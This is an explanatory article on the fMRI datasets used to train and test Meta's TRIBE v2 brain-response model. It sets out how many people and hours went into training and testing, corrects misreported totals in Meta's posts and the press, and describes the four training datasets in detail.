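# The fMRI data behind Meta's TRIBE v2 brain model

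## What fMRI records and what TRIBE v2 predicts

TRIBE v2 is a computer model that predicts how a person's brain responds to video, sound and language. Meta released it in March 2026. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder". Given a film clip, the model estimates what a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record in someone watching it. fMRI tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen.

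Meta's researchers built TRIBE v2 using only brain scans that other groups had already published. The eight collections they used cover 720 volunteers, who watched films or short clips or listened to stories for about 1,118 hours in all. The researchers trained the model on scans from 25 of the volunteers and kept the other 695 for testing. What TRIBE v2 can predict therefore depends on what those recordings contain and what an fMRI scanner can detect.

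### What the scanner measures

Neurons that become more active use more energy, and nearby blood vessels respond with extra blood within about two seconds. Local blood flow rises by 30–50% but oxygen consumption by only 10–15%, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026), so active tissue ends up with more oxygen-rich blood than before. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. When fresh blood flushes this haemoglobin away, the image brightens slightly at that spot. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and TRIBE v2 predicts it.

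The BOLD signal peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, so in a film the response to one line of dialogue is still fading when the next few arrive. The signal also measures neural activity only indirectly. According to Koc and colleagues, it follows the input to a patch of tissue and the processing within it more closely than the firing that carries signals elsewhere.

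An fMRI scanner takes pictures of the whole brain one after another. The time between pictures, called the repetition time or TR, is usually one to two seconds. *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* (Aliko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the eight datasets that Meta reused, in which 86 people were scanned at a TR of one second while they watched full-length films. The scanner took 8,882 pictures of the brain of each person who watched *Pulp Fiction*.

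Each picture consists of small cubes called voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives a count of about 100,000 voxels for a typical dataset from a 3-tesla scanner, a common field strength in research. Cubes fit the cortex badly because it is a folded sheet, so many researchers transfer the voxel values onto a mesh that follows the folds. TRIBE v2 uses a standard mesh called fsaverage5, which has 20,484 points, or vertices. Each vertex represents roughly the same anatomical place in everyone.

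The recordings are noisy because brain activity typically changes the signal by only 0.6–0.8% of its baseline, and very small head movements can change it more. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels throughout the brain and can look like a response to the stimulus. The heartbeat adds its own rhythm to the signal. Near the sinuses and ear canals, where air meets tissue, the signal can disappear. This affects the cortex just above the eyes and the lower temporal lobes, both of which matter for thought and emotion. The timing and shape of the blood response also vary between people and between brain regions. If the same person watches the same film twice, the two recordings agree only in part.

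### From single words to whole films

For most of fMRI's history, researchers dealt with the noise by keeping the stimulus simple. To find where the brain handles action words, they showed a volunteer a list of them and a matched list of object words, and looked for places that responded more to the action words. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, credit such experiments with a clear link between hypothesis and result. If the two lists differ in only one respect, that respect explains the difference in the scans.

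But people seldom encounter words this way. Aliko and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers hear an isolated speech sound and press a button to say whether it was "ba" or "pa", and studies of emotion that use still photographs of exaggerated faces. Findings from such tasks may not apply to a conversation or a story. The stimulus sets are also small, often with fewer than 100 words per condition. Because each laboratory designs stimuli for its own question, the scans are hard to combine and of little use for anything else.

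A naturalistic stimulus is a film, story or podcast of the kind people choose in daily life. Aliko and colleagues treat the term as a matter of degree, from short, static, repeated items to long, changing, multisensory ones with a context. They also cite evidence that measurements are more repeatable during films than during laboratory tasks or rest. Part of the reason is that people lie stiller when they have something to watch, but Aliko and colleagues attribute most of the difference to films engaging the brain in what it normally does.

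Many things vary at once in a film, where a face tends to appear together with a voice, some movement and a turn in the plot. Jain and colleagues warn that natural recordings have little statistical power for any one hypothesis, and that their results are harder to interpret. But other researchers can reuse a recording of someone watching a film to study questions it wasn't made to answer, and Meta's project depends on such reuse.

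### Encoding models, one brain at a time

To make use of such tangled data, researchers build encoding models. An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the brain activity that goes with it. (A decoding model runs in the opposite direction, from brain activity back to the stimulus.) In the notation of Jain and colleagues, the response of a voxel *v* to a stimulus *S* is an unknown function, *f*ᵥ(*S*), and the researcher approximates it in two stages:

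$$f_v(S) \approx g_v(L(S))$$

Here *L* turns the stimulus into features, which are a set of numbers for each moment. These might be the amount of motion in each part of the screen, or the kinds of object in view. In recent work they are mostly embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a piece of text, sound or video. The second function, *g*ᵥ, is traditionally a weighted sum of the features, with weights fitted to the recordings by regression. Because the blood response is slow, researchers also include the features from several earlier moments, and the regression estimates which delays best fit each voxel. Finally, they test the model on held-out data, which are recordings not used in the fitting.

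If the prediction succeeds in some part of the brain, Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude that this part contains some of the information in the features. It is hard to conclude much more from embeddings, because networks trained for quite different purposes can learn similar representations. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large predictive models of the brain in 2026, and that neuroscientists are divided on whether these models will help explain how brains work.

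Researchers have usually fitted encoding models to one person at a time. People differ in how their cortex folds and where each function is located on it, and averaging a group's data on a common template blurs those differences. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend working in each participant's own anatomy and fitting a separate regression for every voxel. Each participant then serves as a complete replication of the experiment.

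The drawback of fitting a separate model to each person is that nothing learned from one brain helps with the next. A volunteer who spent an hour in the scanner gets a model trained on an hour of data, however many other people watched the same film. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), the paper on TRIBE v1, lists this among the main weaknesses of existing encoding models, along with their reliance on weighted sums and on a single kind of input. TRIBE v1 addresses this drawback by training one network on several people together.

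### The encoding score

Meta's researchers grade their models by the encoding score. For each person and each brain location, they compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted signal *p* and the measured signal *m* over all the scans *t* in the test set:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(m_t - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (m_t - \bar{m})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over time. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The encoding score is the mean of these correlations over locations and people.

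Suppose a model predicts the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at one vertex over five scans, and the scanner records 2, 3, 5, 1, 4. Both series average 3. The predictions deviate from that average by −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the measurements by −1, 0, 2, −2, 1. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair gives 2, 0, 0, −2, 2, which add up to 2. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each series, so the denominator is √10 × √10 = 10 and *r* = 2/10 = 0.2. If the scanner had recorded 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 instead, *r* would have been 0.8.

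A correlation of 0.2 could easily be luck over five scans, but it is much harder to get by chance over thousands. In 2025, the best models of whole-brain responses to unfamiliar films scored about 0.2. Doubling every measured value leaves *r* unchanged, so a model can score well by getting the timing of the ups and downs right, even if it gets their overall size wrong.

How good is 0.2, then? No model can predict the noise, so the highest possible score is well below 1. d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling for TRIBE v1 from two films that each participant had watched twice. They correlated the two recordings with each other to obtain ρ_self, and took the ceiling to be

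$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/\rho_{self}}}$$

For example, if the two viewings correlate at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.58. When divided by the ceiling, TRIBE v1's correlation averaged 0.54 across the brain and came close to the maximum in regions that process sound and language. The TRIBE v1 paper equates the 0.54 with 54% of the explainable variance. That looks too high, because explained variance scales with the square of the correlation, so the share is closer to 30%.

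### What goes into TRIBE v2 and what comes out

TRIBE v2 takes three inputs, though some can be missing, as with a silent film or a podcast: the video, the soundtrack and a transcript with the time of each word. Existing AI models, one for each input, turn these into embeddings twice a second. A network that Meta trained on the brain scans then converts the embeddings, 100 seconds at a time, into a predicted BOLD signal. The output is one value per second for each of the 20,484 cortical vertices, or about two million numbers for a 100-second window. TRIBE v2 can also predict the signal in 8,802 voxels in deeper regions such as the hippocampus and the amygdala. To allow for the slow blood response, it matches each moment of brain activity with the stimulus from five seconds earlier. By default it predicts the response of people in general, not a particular person. *Boosting Brain-to-Image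 Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses the model this way to generate synthetic scans for photographs. Each photograph must first be turned into a three-second video in which nothing moves, a kind of input the training data did not include.

### From TRIBE v1 to TRIBE v2

The first version of TRIBE grew out of the Algonauts Project challenge, a contest held every two years in which teams predict brain activity that the organisers have withheld. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) sets out that year's rules. The data came from the Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal, which scanned four people while each watched almost 80 hours of film and television. The organisers averaged the voxels into 1,000 regions, or parcels. Teams trained their models on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. They could practise on a seventh season,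 but only films unlike the training material counted towards the final ranking. The organisers' simple linear model scored 0.20 on the seventh season and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

TRIBE v1 came first among 263 teams with a score of 0.2146, more than twice that baseline. It scored 0.3195 on the seventh season of *Friends*. On the unfamiliar films, its scores ranged from 0.2604 for *Pulp Fiction* to 0.1686 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The same network predicted some brains a good deal better than others, with averages for the four people ranging from 0.2381 to 0.1720.

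d'Ascoli and colleagues called the winning margin substantial, since it exceeded the gap between second and fifth place. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, saw a much closer race. They belonged to the team that came fourth, so they had a stake in the matter, but the leaderboard bears them out: 0.006 separated first place from fourth. The runners-up had a version that scored 0.2125 but missed the deadline, and the fourth-placed team reckoned that one more hour would have brought it to 0.2117. All the leading teams fed embeddings from ready-made AI models into their own networks, and the fourth-placed network was entirely linear. In the view of Scotti and Tripathy, what decided first place was ensembling, the practice of averaging many variants of a model. Meta's team had combined 1,000 of them. The contest is therefore weak evidence for any particular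 network design. It says more for a recipe that the top teams shared, which was good embeddings and a great many hours of scans.

The TRIBE v1 paper lists coarse parcels and a small number of participants among the model's limits, and TRIBE v2 addresses both. Meta announced TRIBE v2 on 26 March 2026 in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) and released a paper, the code, the trained model and an online demonstration with it. The paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv in May. Meta advertised a 70-fold gain in resolution over similar models. Compared with TRIBE v1, the gain is about twentyfold, from 1,000 parcels to 20,484 vertices, or 29-fold with the deeper voxels included. Averaging over a parcel smooths away some of the noise, so finer resolution makes the task harder, and an encoding score for TRIBE v2 is not directly comparable with the contest-winning score of 0.2146.

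## How many people and hours were used

The 25 people in the training group were scanned for a total of 451.6 hours, and the 695 in the test group for a total of 666.1 hours. Many accounts give only the combined total, and some describe all of it as training data. The breakdown comes from the TRIBE v2 paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026).

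| Dataset | Material | People | Hours of fMRI | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | 67.2 |
| BoldMoments | three-second video clips | 10 | 61.9 | 6.2 |
| Lebel2023 | spoken stories | 8 | 85.8 | 10.7 |
| Wen2017 | silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| **Training subtotal** | | **25** | **451.6** | **18.1** |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | full-length films | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 |
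| Le Petit Prince | a book read aloud | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 |
| Narratives | spoken stories | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 |
| Human Connectome Project | film | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 |
| **Test subtotal** | | **695** | **666.1** | **1.0** |
| **Total** | | **720** | **1,117.7** | **1.6** |

The 25 training participants are 3.5% of the volunteers but account for 40% of the scanning time. Four of them, all from Courtois NeuroMod, supplied about 60% of the training data. Researchers call datasets like the four used for training "deep" because they contain many hours from each of a few people. The test datasets are "wide", with many people and little scanning for each. In Narratives, for example, volunteers contributed an average of 27 minutes each.

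d'Ascoli and colleagues give two reasons for dividing the data this way. They cite earlier research in which encoding models made better predictions after training on deep datasets. They also wanted to test whether TRIBE v2 could predict the average response of a group, and a reliable average needs many people. If the noise in each recording is independent, it shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. An average over 100 people therefore contains a tenth of the noise of a single scan, while an average over four people still contains half.

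The split also matters because one of the paper's main findings is that TRIBE v2 can predict the responses of people it has no data on. If Meta had trained the model on all 720 volunteers, as some have reported, the study would have had no such people to test it on.

### The participant list in the released model

Anyone can check the count of 25 participants in the configuration file that Meta released with the trained model. The file contains the settings of the training run, including the data used. It lists the paper's four training datasets and none of the test datasets. It also numbers the participants from 0 to 24, because the model has a separate output layer for each one. Four participants are from Courtois NeuroMod, ten from BoldMoments, eight from Lebel2023 and three from Wen2017.

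Some settings in the file differ from those in the paper. For example, the released model was trained in batches of 8 windows, while the paper gives a batch size of 16. So the released model may not be the one that produced every result in the paper. But the file and an appendix to the paper both give 25 people for training and 695 for testing.

The test participants contributed to training in one experiment. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on half of each participant's recordings to see how well it could adapt to a new person. The configuration file shows that the released model's training data does not include those recordings.

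### What Meta and the press reported

Meta gave several different figures at launch. Its post on X mentioned "500+ hours" of recordings from "700+ people". Its blog post mentioned "more than 700 healthy volunteers" but gave no hours. The paper's abstract gives "over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects". Meta's research site has the same abstract, dated 26 March, but lists the authors in a different order, as Banville, King and colleagues (2026).

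Meta did use data from 720 people, so none of these statements is strictly false. But its blog post is easy to misread, because it contrasts TRIBE v1, "trained on the low-resolution fMRI recordings of four individuals", with the "massive dataset" of more than 700 volunteers behind TRIBE v2. The larger figure includes everyone whose data Meta used, but only 25 of them were in the training set, up from four for TRIBE v1. The hours of training data rose much less, because those same four people are in the new training set and still supply most of it. If TRIBE v1 used the same 268.7 hours from them, the training data grew by about two-thirds.

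The blog post also lists images among what the volunteers saw, although none of the eight datasets consists of still images. This probably refers to a ninth collection, Individual Brain Charting, in which volunteers did a long series of standard laboratory experiments. d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated some of these experiments with TRIBE v2 and compared the results with the real scans. They did not count those volunteers among the 720.

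Several journalists mistook the full total for the training set. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* says the model "was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI data from 720 subjects". The article attributes this to the paper, but the paper's abstract says only that the researchers used a dataset of that size to demonstrate the model's accuracy. heise online's *Meta FAIR* likewise reports more than 700 people and "over 1115 hours of training material". The correct split was available to reporters from the start. The Daily Pac's *Meta Releases TRIBE v2* (2026), a repost of a March article from the news site MarkTechPost, gives 451.6 hours from 25 people for training and 1,117.7 hours from 720 people overall.

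The "500+ hours" in the X post remains unexplained. Although 1,117.7 hours is more than 500, "500+" would be an odd way to advertise it. The closest subtotal, the 451.6 hours of training data, is below 500 and comes from 25 people, not 700. Leaving out some of the datasets doesn't produce the figure either, because any combination of whole datasets that includes at least 700 people comes to at least 728 hours. It also doesn't look like an early count that Meta later revised, since the larger totals were already public in March.

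The claim has nevertheless entered the research literature. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) describes the model as "trained on 500+ hours of fMRI from 700+ individuals".

This mistake doesn't change Sahu and Pandey's measurements, but it affects how readers understand their explanation. They argue that a model trained on a group of people smooths away the individual differences that might predict behaviour. Readers who believe the group had 700 members will imagine a much broader average than the one Meta's model learned. Most YouTube videos combine pictures, sound and speech, and the model learned from only four people for that kind of material, because Courtois NeuroMod is the only training dataset that has all three.

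### What counts as an hour

The fMRI totals are in person-hours, meaning the researchers added up the length of every recording from every participant. If 100 people watch the same one-hour film, they produce 100 hours of fMRI. In the Human Connectome Project data, 176 people watched about one hour of film, which produced 178.7 hours of scans.

In Lebel2023, some people heard more than others. All eight participants listened to the same 27 stories, which last 370 minutes together, and three of them heard another 57 stories lasting 629 minutes. That is 999 minutes of distinct audio, or just under 17 hours. The listening time is

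$$8 \times 370 + 3 \times 629 = 4{,}847 \text{ minutes} \approx 80.8 \text{ hours}$$

The paper gives 85.8 hours of fMRI for this dataset. Repeated stories, or scanning before and after each story, might explain the extra five hours.

Showing people the same material several times also increases the person-hours. Wen2017 contains only 3.1 hours of video, but its three participants each spent 11.7 hours in the scanner, so they must have seen the material almost four times on average. Averaging the recordings from repeated viewings reduces the noise, but the repeats add no new scenes or sentences for a model to learn from.

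The paper's summary table lists a total of 121.1 hours of video and 142.4 hours of audio, but the video total seems to overstate how much distinct material there is. For most datasets, the table seems to count each film or story once, though a film with sound counts towards both video and audio. The exception is BoldMoments, whose 1,102 three-second clips would take 55 minutes to watch once but are listed as 33.2 hours of video.

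The number makes sense if it counts every showing of every clip to every person. The creators of BoldMoments divided the clips into a training set, which each participant saw three times, and a test set, which each participant saw ten times. Suppose that there were 1,000 training clips and 102 test clips. Each person then watched

$$(1{,}000 \times 3 + 102 \times 10) \times 3 \text{ seconds} = 12{,}060 \text{ seconds} = 3.35 \text{ hours}$$

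of video, and ten people watched 33.5 hours, within 1% of the listed figure. Working backwards from 33.2 hours gives about 97 test clips, so the assumed split fits well, if not perfectly.

Even these 33 hours are little more than half of the 61.9 hours of fMRI in BoldMoments. The remaining hours were presumably recorded between clips. An hour of fMRI in this dataset therefore contains much less viewing than an hour recorded during an uninterrupted film.

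With BoldMoments corrected to 55 minutes, the eight datasets contain roughly 114 hours of distinct films, clips and stories, about a tenth of the advertised total. The training datasets contain about 85 of those hours, three-quarters of which are the *Friends* episodes and films from Courtois NeuroMod. These estimates use the longer of the video and audio figures for each dataset and assume the other entries contain no repeats. If some do, the true amount is smaller.

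Only part of the 451.6 hours was used to fit the model. d'Ascoli and colleagues held back some of each training dataset to measure the encoding score on films and stories that were new to the model. They used the test portion chosen by the dataset's creators if there was one, and otherwise held out a random 10% of the films, stories or podcasts. The BoldMoments calculation only works if the test clips are included, which suggests that the paper's hours include the held-out material. If a tenth of every dataset was held out, about 406 hours remained for fitting.

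The paper also reports 5,094 "sessions", but they vary so much in length that the total means little. In the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, a session is one person watching one film, which takes almost two hours. In BoldMoments, each person has 52 sessions of about seven minutes.

### Mismatches within the paper

The paper's summary table lists 176 participants from the Human Connectome Project, but its description of that dataset lists 167. The larger number is almost certainly right, and 167 is probably a typo with two digits swapped. Elsewhere, d'Ascoli and colleagues count 262 film watchers in the test data, which is 176 plus the 86 from the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database. The total of 720 also includes the 176, and would be 711 with 167.

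For Courtois NeuroMod, the table gives 268.7 hours and the text gives 265. The table's figure is about 67 hours for each of the four people, but another passage gives over 80 hours per person, or more than 320 in total. The higher number may include recordings that the organisers of the Algonauts contest withheld to judge entries.

The text also rounds the test data to 326 hours of listening and 338 hours of film watching, which total 664 hours, about two fewer than in the table. Adding 664 to the training subtotal of 451.6 gives 1,115.6, which may be where heise online got its figure of 1,115 hours.

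## The four datasets the model learned from

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on recordings that four research groups had made for their own studies. All four used 3-tesla scanners but showed volunteers different material and gave them different instructions.

| Dataset | What volunteers saw or heard | Instructions | TR | Showings of each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | films and television with sound | watch | 1.49 s | one, or two for some films |
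| Lebel2023 | spoken stories | listen | 2 s | one, or at least five for a test story |
| BoldMoments | three-second clips without sound | look at a central cross and press a button when it darkens | 1.75 s | three or ten |
| Wen2017 | eight-minute sequences of clips without sound | look at a central cross | 2 s | two or ten |

### Films and television: Courtois NeuroMod

The Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling, or Courtois NeuroMod, has scanned six volunteers in Montreal for an unusually long time during many kinds of task, some of them tightly controlled experiments. A donation from the Courtois foundation pays for the project. Gifford and colleagues chose its scans of volunteers watching film and television for the Algonauts contest because they were the largest collection of fMRI responses to such material, and deep networks need a lot of data. D'Ascoli and colleagues used the scans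 of the four volunteers whose data the contest had released, since the other two volunteers' scans were not public.

The six seasons of *Friends* last about 55 hours, and the four films last about ten. The films were *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*. The volunteers saw *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice and everything else once, which probably explains why each person has 67.2 hours of scans for 64.5 hours of material.

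Four people each watched 55 hours of *Friends*, for a total of 220 person-hours, almost half of the 451.6 training hours. The same six characters do most of the talking, often in the same few rooms. This probably helps explain why TRIBE v1 did much better on a new season of *Friends* than on unfamiliar films, though differences in noise between the recordings may account for some of the gap.

Courtois NeuroMod's scanner records four slices of the brain at once, which lets it cover the whole brain in 1.49 seconds, according to the project's documentation. The machine is a Siemens Prisma Fit at a geriatric research institute affiliated with the University of Montreal, according to C-PIP's *Image acquisition*, a guide to the project's scans. *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses* (2025) describes how the team cut the episodes and films into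 slightly overlapping clips to keep each run bearable. The volunteers watched on a projection screen and listened through in-ear headphones with extra protection against scanner noise. The team changed this protection for the fifth and sixth seasons of *Friends*, so the soundtrack may have sounded slightly different to the volunteers in those seasons.

The four volunteers' recordings don't seem to be equally good. In the Algonauts contest, all five leading teams scored lowest on the same volunteer, with scores of 0.166 to 0.180, compared with 0.200 to 0.238 for the other three. Since this happened with five different models, the cause probably lies in the scans or the volunteer. Noisier scans would lower the scores, and so would a volunteer whose attention wandered.

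### Stories: Lebel2023

Lebel2023 comes from Alexander Huth's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*. As an alternative to experiments with isolated words, they wanted to record each person listening to enough natural speech to fit a separate model to every voxel.

The volunteers, three women and five men aged 21 to 34, listened to stories in the scanner. Most of the stories come from *The Moth*, a podcast where people talk about their own lives without a script. Each story has a single speaker and no dialogue. The laboratory transcribed the stories by hand and checked the timing of every word, so the dataset suits a model that takes timed transcripts as input.

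All eight volunteers heard 26 stories once, totaling 320 minutes. In each of five sessions, they also heard "Where There's Smoke", a ten-minute story that LeBel and colleagues reserved for testing their models. The 370 minutes reported for this basic set count that story five times. Three of the volunteers did ten more sessions for the extended set, which added either 57 or 55 stories, as LeBel and colleagues give both numbers. The two sets total 17 hours of listening time, or about 16 hours of distinct audio once the repeats are removed.

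Five of the eight people listened for 6.2 hours each and the other three for 16.7, so the average of 10.7 hours is not typical of anyone. Those three account for 62% of the listening time. They may have heard more, because *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, which appears to reuse these recordings, reports ten playings of "Where There's Smoke" for each of them. Five more playings for each of the three would add about 2.5 hours in total. The scanner also ran for ten seconds of silence before and after every story, which adds a similar amount. Together, these could explain the five extra hours in Meta's figure for this dataset.

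The laboratory made a foam case to fit each volunteer's head, and average head movement from scan to scan stayed at or below 0.33 mm for every story, under the 0.5 mm that researchers often treat as the limit for good data. One volunteer's scan of one story is missing. The recordings differ in quality mainly in how consistently people's brains responded to the same story. LeBel and colleagues correlated the five recordings of "Where There's Smoke" with each other and found the highest agreement in the three people who did the extra sessions, so the longest recordings in Lebel2023 are also the cleanest.

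### Silent clips: BoldMoments and Wen2017

The other two training datasets contain video without sound, because their creators were studying vision. *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision*, a 2016 study by Wen, Shi and colleagues at Purdue University, used one of them to test whether AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, could also predict how the brain responds to moving pictures. The network could do this for nearly the whole visual cortex, though less well in the areas that run from the back of the head towards the top.

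BoldMoments comes from a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Freie Universität Berlin. In *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*, Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) used three-second videos as a middle ground between photographs and films. Three seconds are long enough to show a complete action, such as someone opening a door. In a longer clip, the person might then walk into the kitchen and take off a jacket, making it hard to tell which action caused which response.

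Two team members picked the 1,102 clips from a larger research collection. They looked for movement and everyday settings, and avoided blur, overlaid text and anything upsetting. The team reserved 102 of the clips for testing. The ten volunteers, six of them women, were 27 years old on average.

The scanning schedule explains the gap between viewing time and scanning time in BoldMoments. Each volunteer completed 40 runs with training clips and 12 with test clips:

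$$40 \times 416.5 + 12 \times 469 = 22{,}288 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.19 \text{ hours}$$

Ten volunteers at 6.19 hours each make 61.9 hours, the figure in Meta's paper. Clips were on the screen for only 3.35 of each person's 6.19 hours. The remaining time included a one-second pause after each clip, trials that showed only a grey screen (a quarter of all trials), and a short wait at the start and end of every run.

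A new trial started every four seconds, before the BOLD response to the previous clip had peaked. The clips came in random order, so a 100-second window of this dataset contains about 19 unrelated events. These clips can teach TRIBE v2 how the brain responds to a brief action, but not how it follows a plot.

Wen2017 uses more continuous material. Wen and colleagues joined 374 clips from YouTube and a stock-video site into a 2.4-hour training film, and another 598 into a 40-minute test film. Clips average 23 seconds in the training film and four seconds in the test film. Over several days, three women aged 22 to 25 watched the training film twice and the test film ten times, in eight-minute segments.

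Both groups asked their volunteers to keep their eyes on a cross in the middle of the screen. Each patch of the early visual cortex responds to one part of the visual field, so the same frame produces a different pattern of activity when the eyes move. Lahner and colleagues had their volunteers practise before each session by looking at flickering dots that blend into an even grey as long as the eyes stay still. In the scanner, the cross darkened during some of the blank trials, and the volunteers pressed a button when they noticed. They caught 96% of the changes, which is good evidence that they were awake and looking at the right place.

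The picture also differed in size, spanning about 20 degrees of the visual field in Wen2017 and five in BoldMoments. That means it covered roughly sixteen times as much area in Wen2017. TRIBE v2 receives the frames of a video but not how large they appeared to the viewer, so it can account for such differences only through what it learns about each person.

Lahner and colleagues compared their scans with hundreds of others from similar machines. Every volunteer's scans were typical or better on all the quality measures except the signal-to-noise ratio within individual brain images. Responses to the test clips were repeatable across much of the visual cortex and, in places, as far forward as the frontal lobe.

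Wen2017 is an older dataset with coarser voxels, which are 3.5 mm wide and have nearly three times the volume of those in BoldMoments. Wen and colleagues compared the two viewings of the training film to map the areas that responded consistently. The map covered about 17% of the cortex, even after they slightly enlarged it. TRIBE v2 also has to predict the rest of the cortex, where most of the activity in this dataset has little to do with the video. Wen2017 and Lebel2023 also contain slow signal drifts, which d'Ascoli and colleagues had to remove because the drifts could inflate their model's score.

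### Soundtracks the volunteers didn't hear

The TRIBE v2 and BoldMoments papers conflict on whether the BoldMoments volunteers watched videos with sound. In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the material as "videos with sound but no speech", list 32.2 hours of audio for it and call Wen2017 the only dataset without sound. But Lahner and colleagues write in the BoldMoments paper that each trial consisted of a "3 s silent video presentation".

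Lahner and colleagues ran the experiment, so their account is more likely to be right. The results for TRIBE v2 also support it. In BoldMoments, as in Wen2017, the model's predictions were most accurate in the visual cortex. In Courtois NeuroMod, where people did hear the soundtrack, accuracy had a second peak in the areas that process sound.

The likely explanation is that the video files still contain their original soundtracks. Meta's training settings include a step that extracts audio from video files. If that step ran on BoldMoments, the network received sounds, such as a dog barking, paired with scans of people who had watched the videos without sound.

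This could teach the model that some sounds produce no response in the auditory cortex. The effect is probably limited, because each training participant has a separate output layer that can learn to ignore the sound. Meta also blanked out each type of input 30% of the time during training, so the network trained on silent video too. But the unseen-subject layer, which predicts a typical person's response, learns from all the datasets together, so its predictions for sounds other than speech might be too weak. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not test whether they are.

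The mistake also matters for how well the training data cover sound. If BoldMoments was silent, almost all the music, traffic and animal sounds in the data came from *Friends* and the four films, which only four of the 25 volunteers watched. The model would have learned nearly everything about responses to such sounds from those four people.

### Why Meta trained on deep datasets

To argue for deep datasets, d'Ascoli and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on scaling laws for language encoding models by Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth. Huth's laboratory also recorded Lebel2023.

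LeBel and colleagues provide some evidence that long recordings are valuable. They fitted separate encoding models to the same volunteer's responses to different numbers of stories, drawing 15 random selections of stories for each number. Models trained on more stories better predicted the response to a new one. Two models trained on entirely different stories also had more similar weights when each was trained on more stories, so the weights depended less on which stories were selected.

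Performance improved less with each added story, and in the basic set it seemed to level off. LeBel and colleagues cite a later study of the three volunteers with extra sessions, in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The two findings are compatible because a logarithmic curve also keeps flattening. On such a curve, each doubling of the data brings the same improvement, so going from 10 to 20 hours helps only as much as going from 5 to 10.

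This comparison is convincing for a model of one person because it holds the person constant. Comparing volunteers with each other would be misleading, since the three with the longest recordings in Lebel2023 also have the cleanest ones. But TRIBE v2 is a network shared across people, so the relevant question is whether it would learn more from 450 hours of recordings spread over 25 people or over several hundred. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no version trained on the wide datasets instead, so we can't tell from their paper.

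One reason to expect deep datasets to do well is that each participant's output layer learns only from that person's scans. At one value per second, a Courtois NeuroMod volunteer provides about 242,000 examples for every point on the cortex, while an average volunteer in Narratives, one of the wide datasets, would provide about 1,600. But scans from several hundred people would better help the network learn how brains differ and what a typical response looks like.

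### Four people supply most of the training hours

How much the dominance of the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers matters depends on how the model counts its errors. TRIBE v2 learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the scans. If every second of every recording counts equally, the quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{25}\sum_{t=1}^{n_s}\lVert y_{s,t}-\hat{y}_{s,t}\rVert^2$$

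Here *y* is the measured activity of person *s* at second *t*, *ŷ* is the prediction, *n*ₛ is the number of seconds recorded from that person and *N* is the total for everyone. Each person's weight is *n*ₛ/*N*, which is 14.9% for a Courtois NeuroMod volunteer and 1.4% for a BoldMoments volunteer, so errors on the Courtois NeuroMod volunteer count about eleven times as much overall.

Researchers can correct such an imbalance by giving more weight to the shorter recordings. They could make every person count equally, or every dataset:

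| Dataset | Share by hours | Every person equal | Every dataset equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | 59.5% | 16% | 25% |
| Lebel2023 | 19.0% | 32% | 25% |
| BoldMoments | 13.7% | 40% | 25% |
| Wen2017 | 7.8% | 12% | 25% |

It is not entirely clear whether Meta did this. The guide to the published code, *TRIBE v2*, lists "subject weighting" among the functions in one of its files, but the training run may not have called it. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe an ordinary squared error and mention no weights, and the settings released with the trained model contain no option for them. The released model most likely learned from the recordings in proportion to their length.

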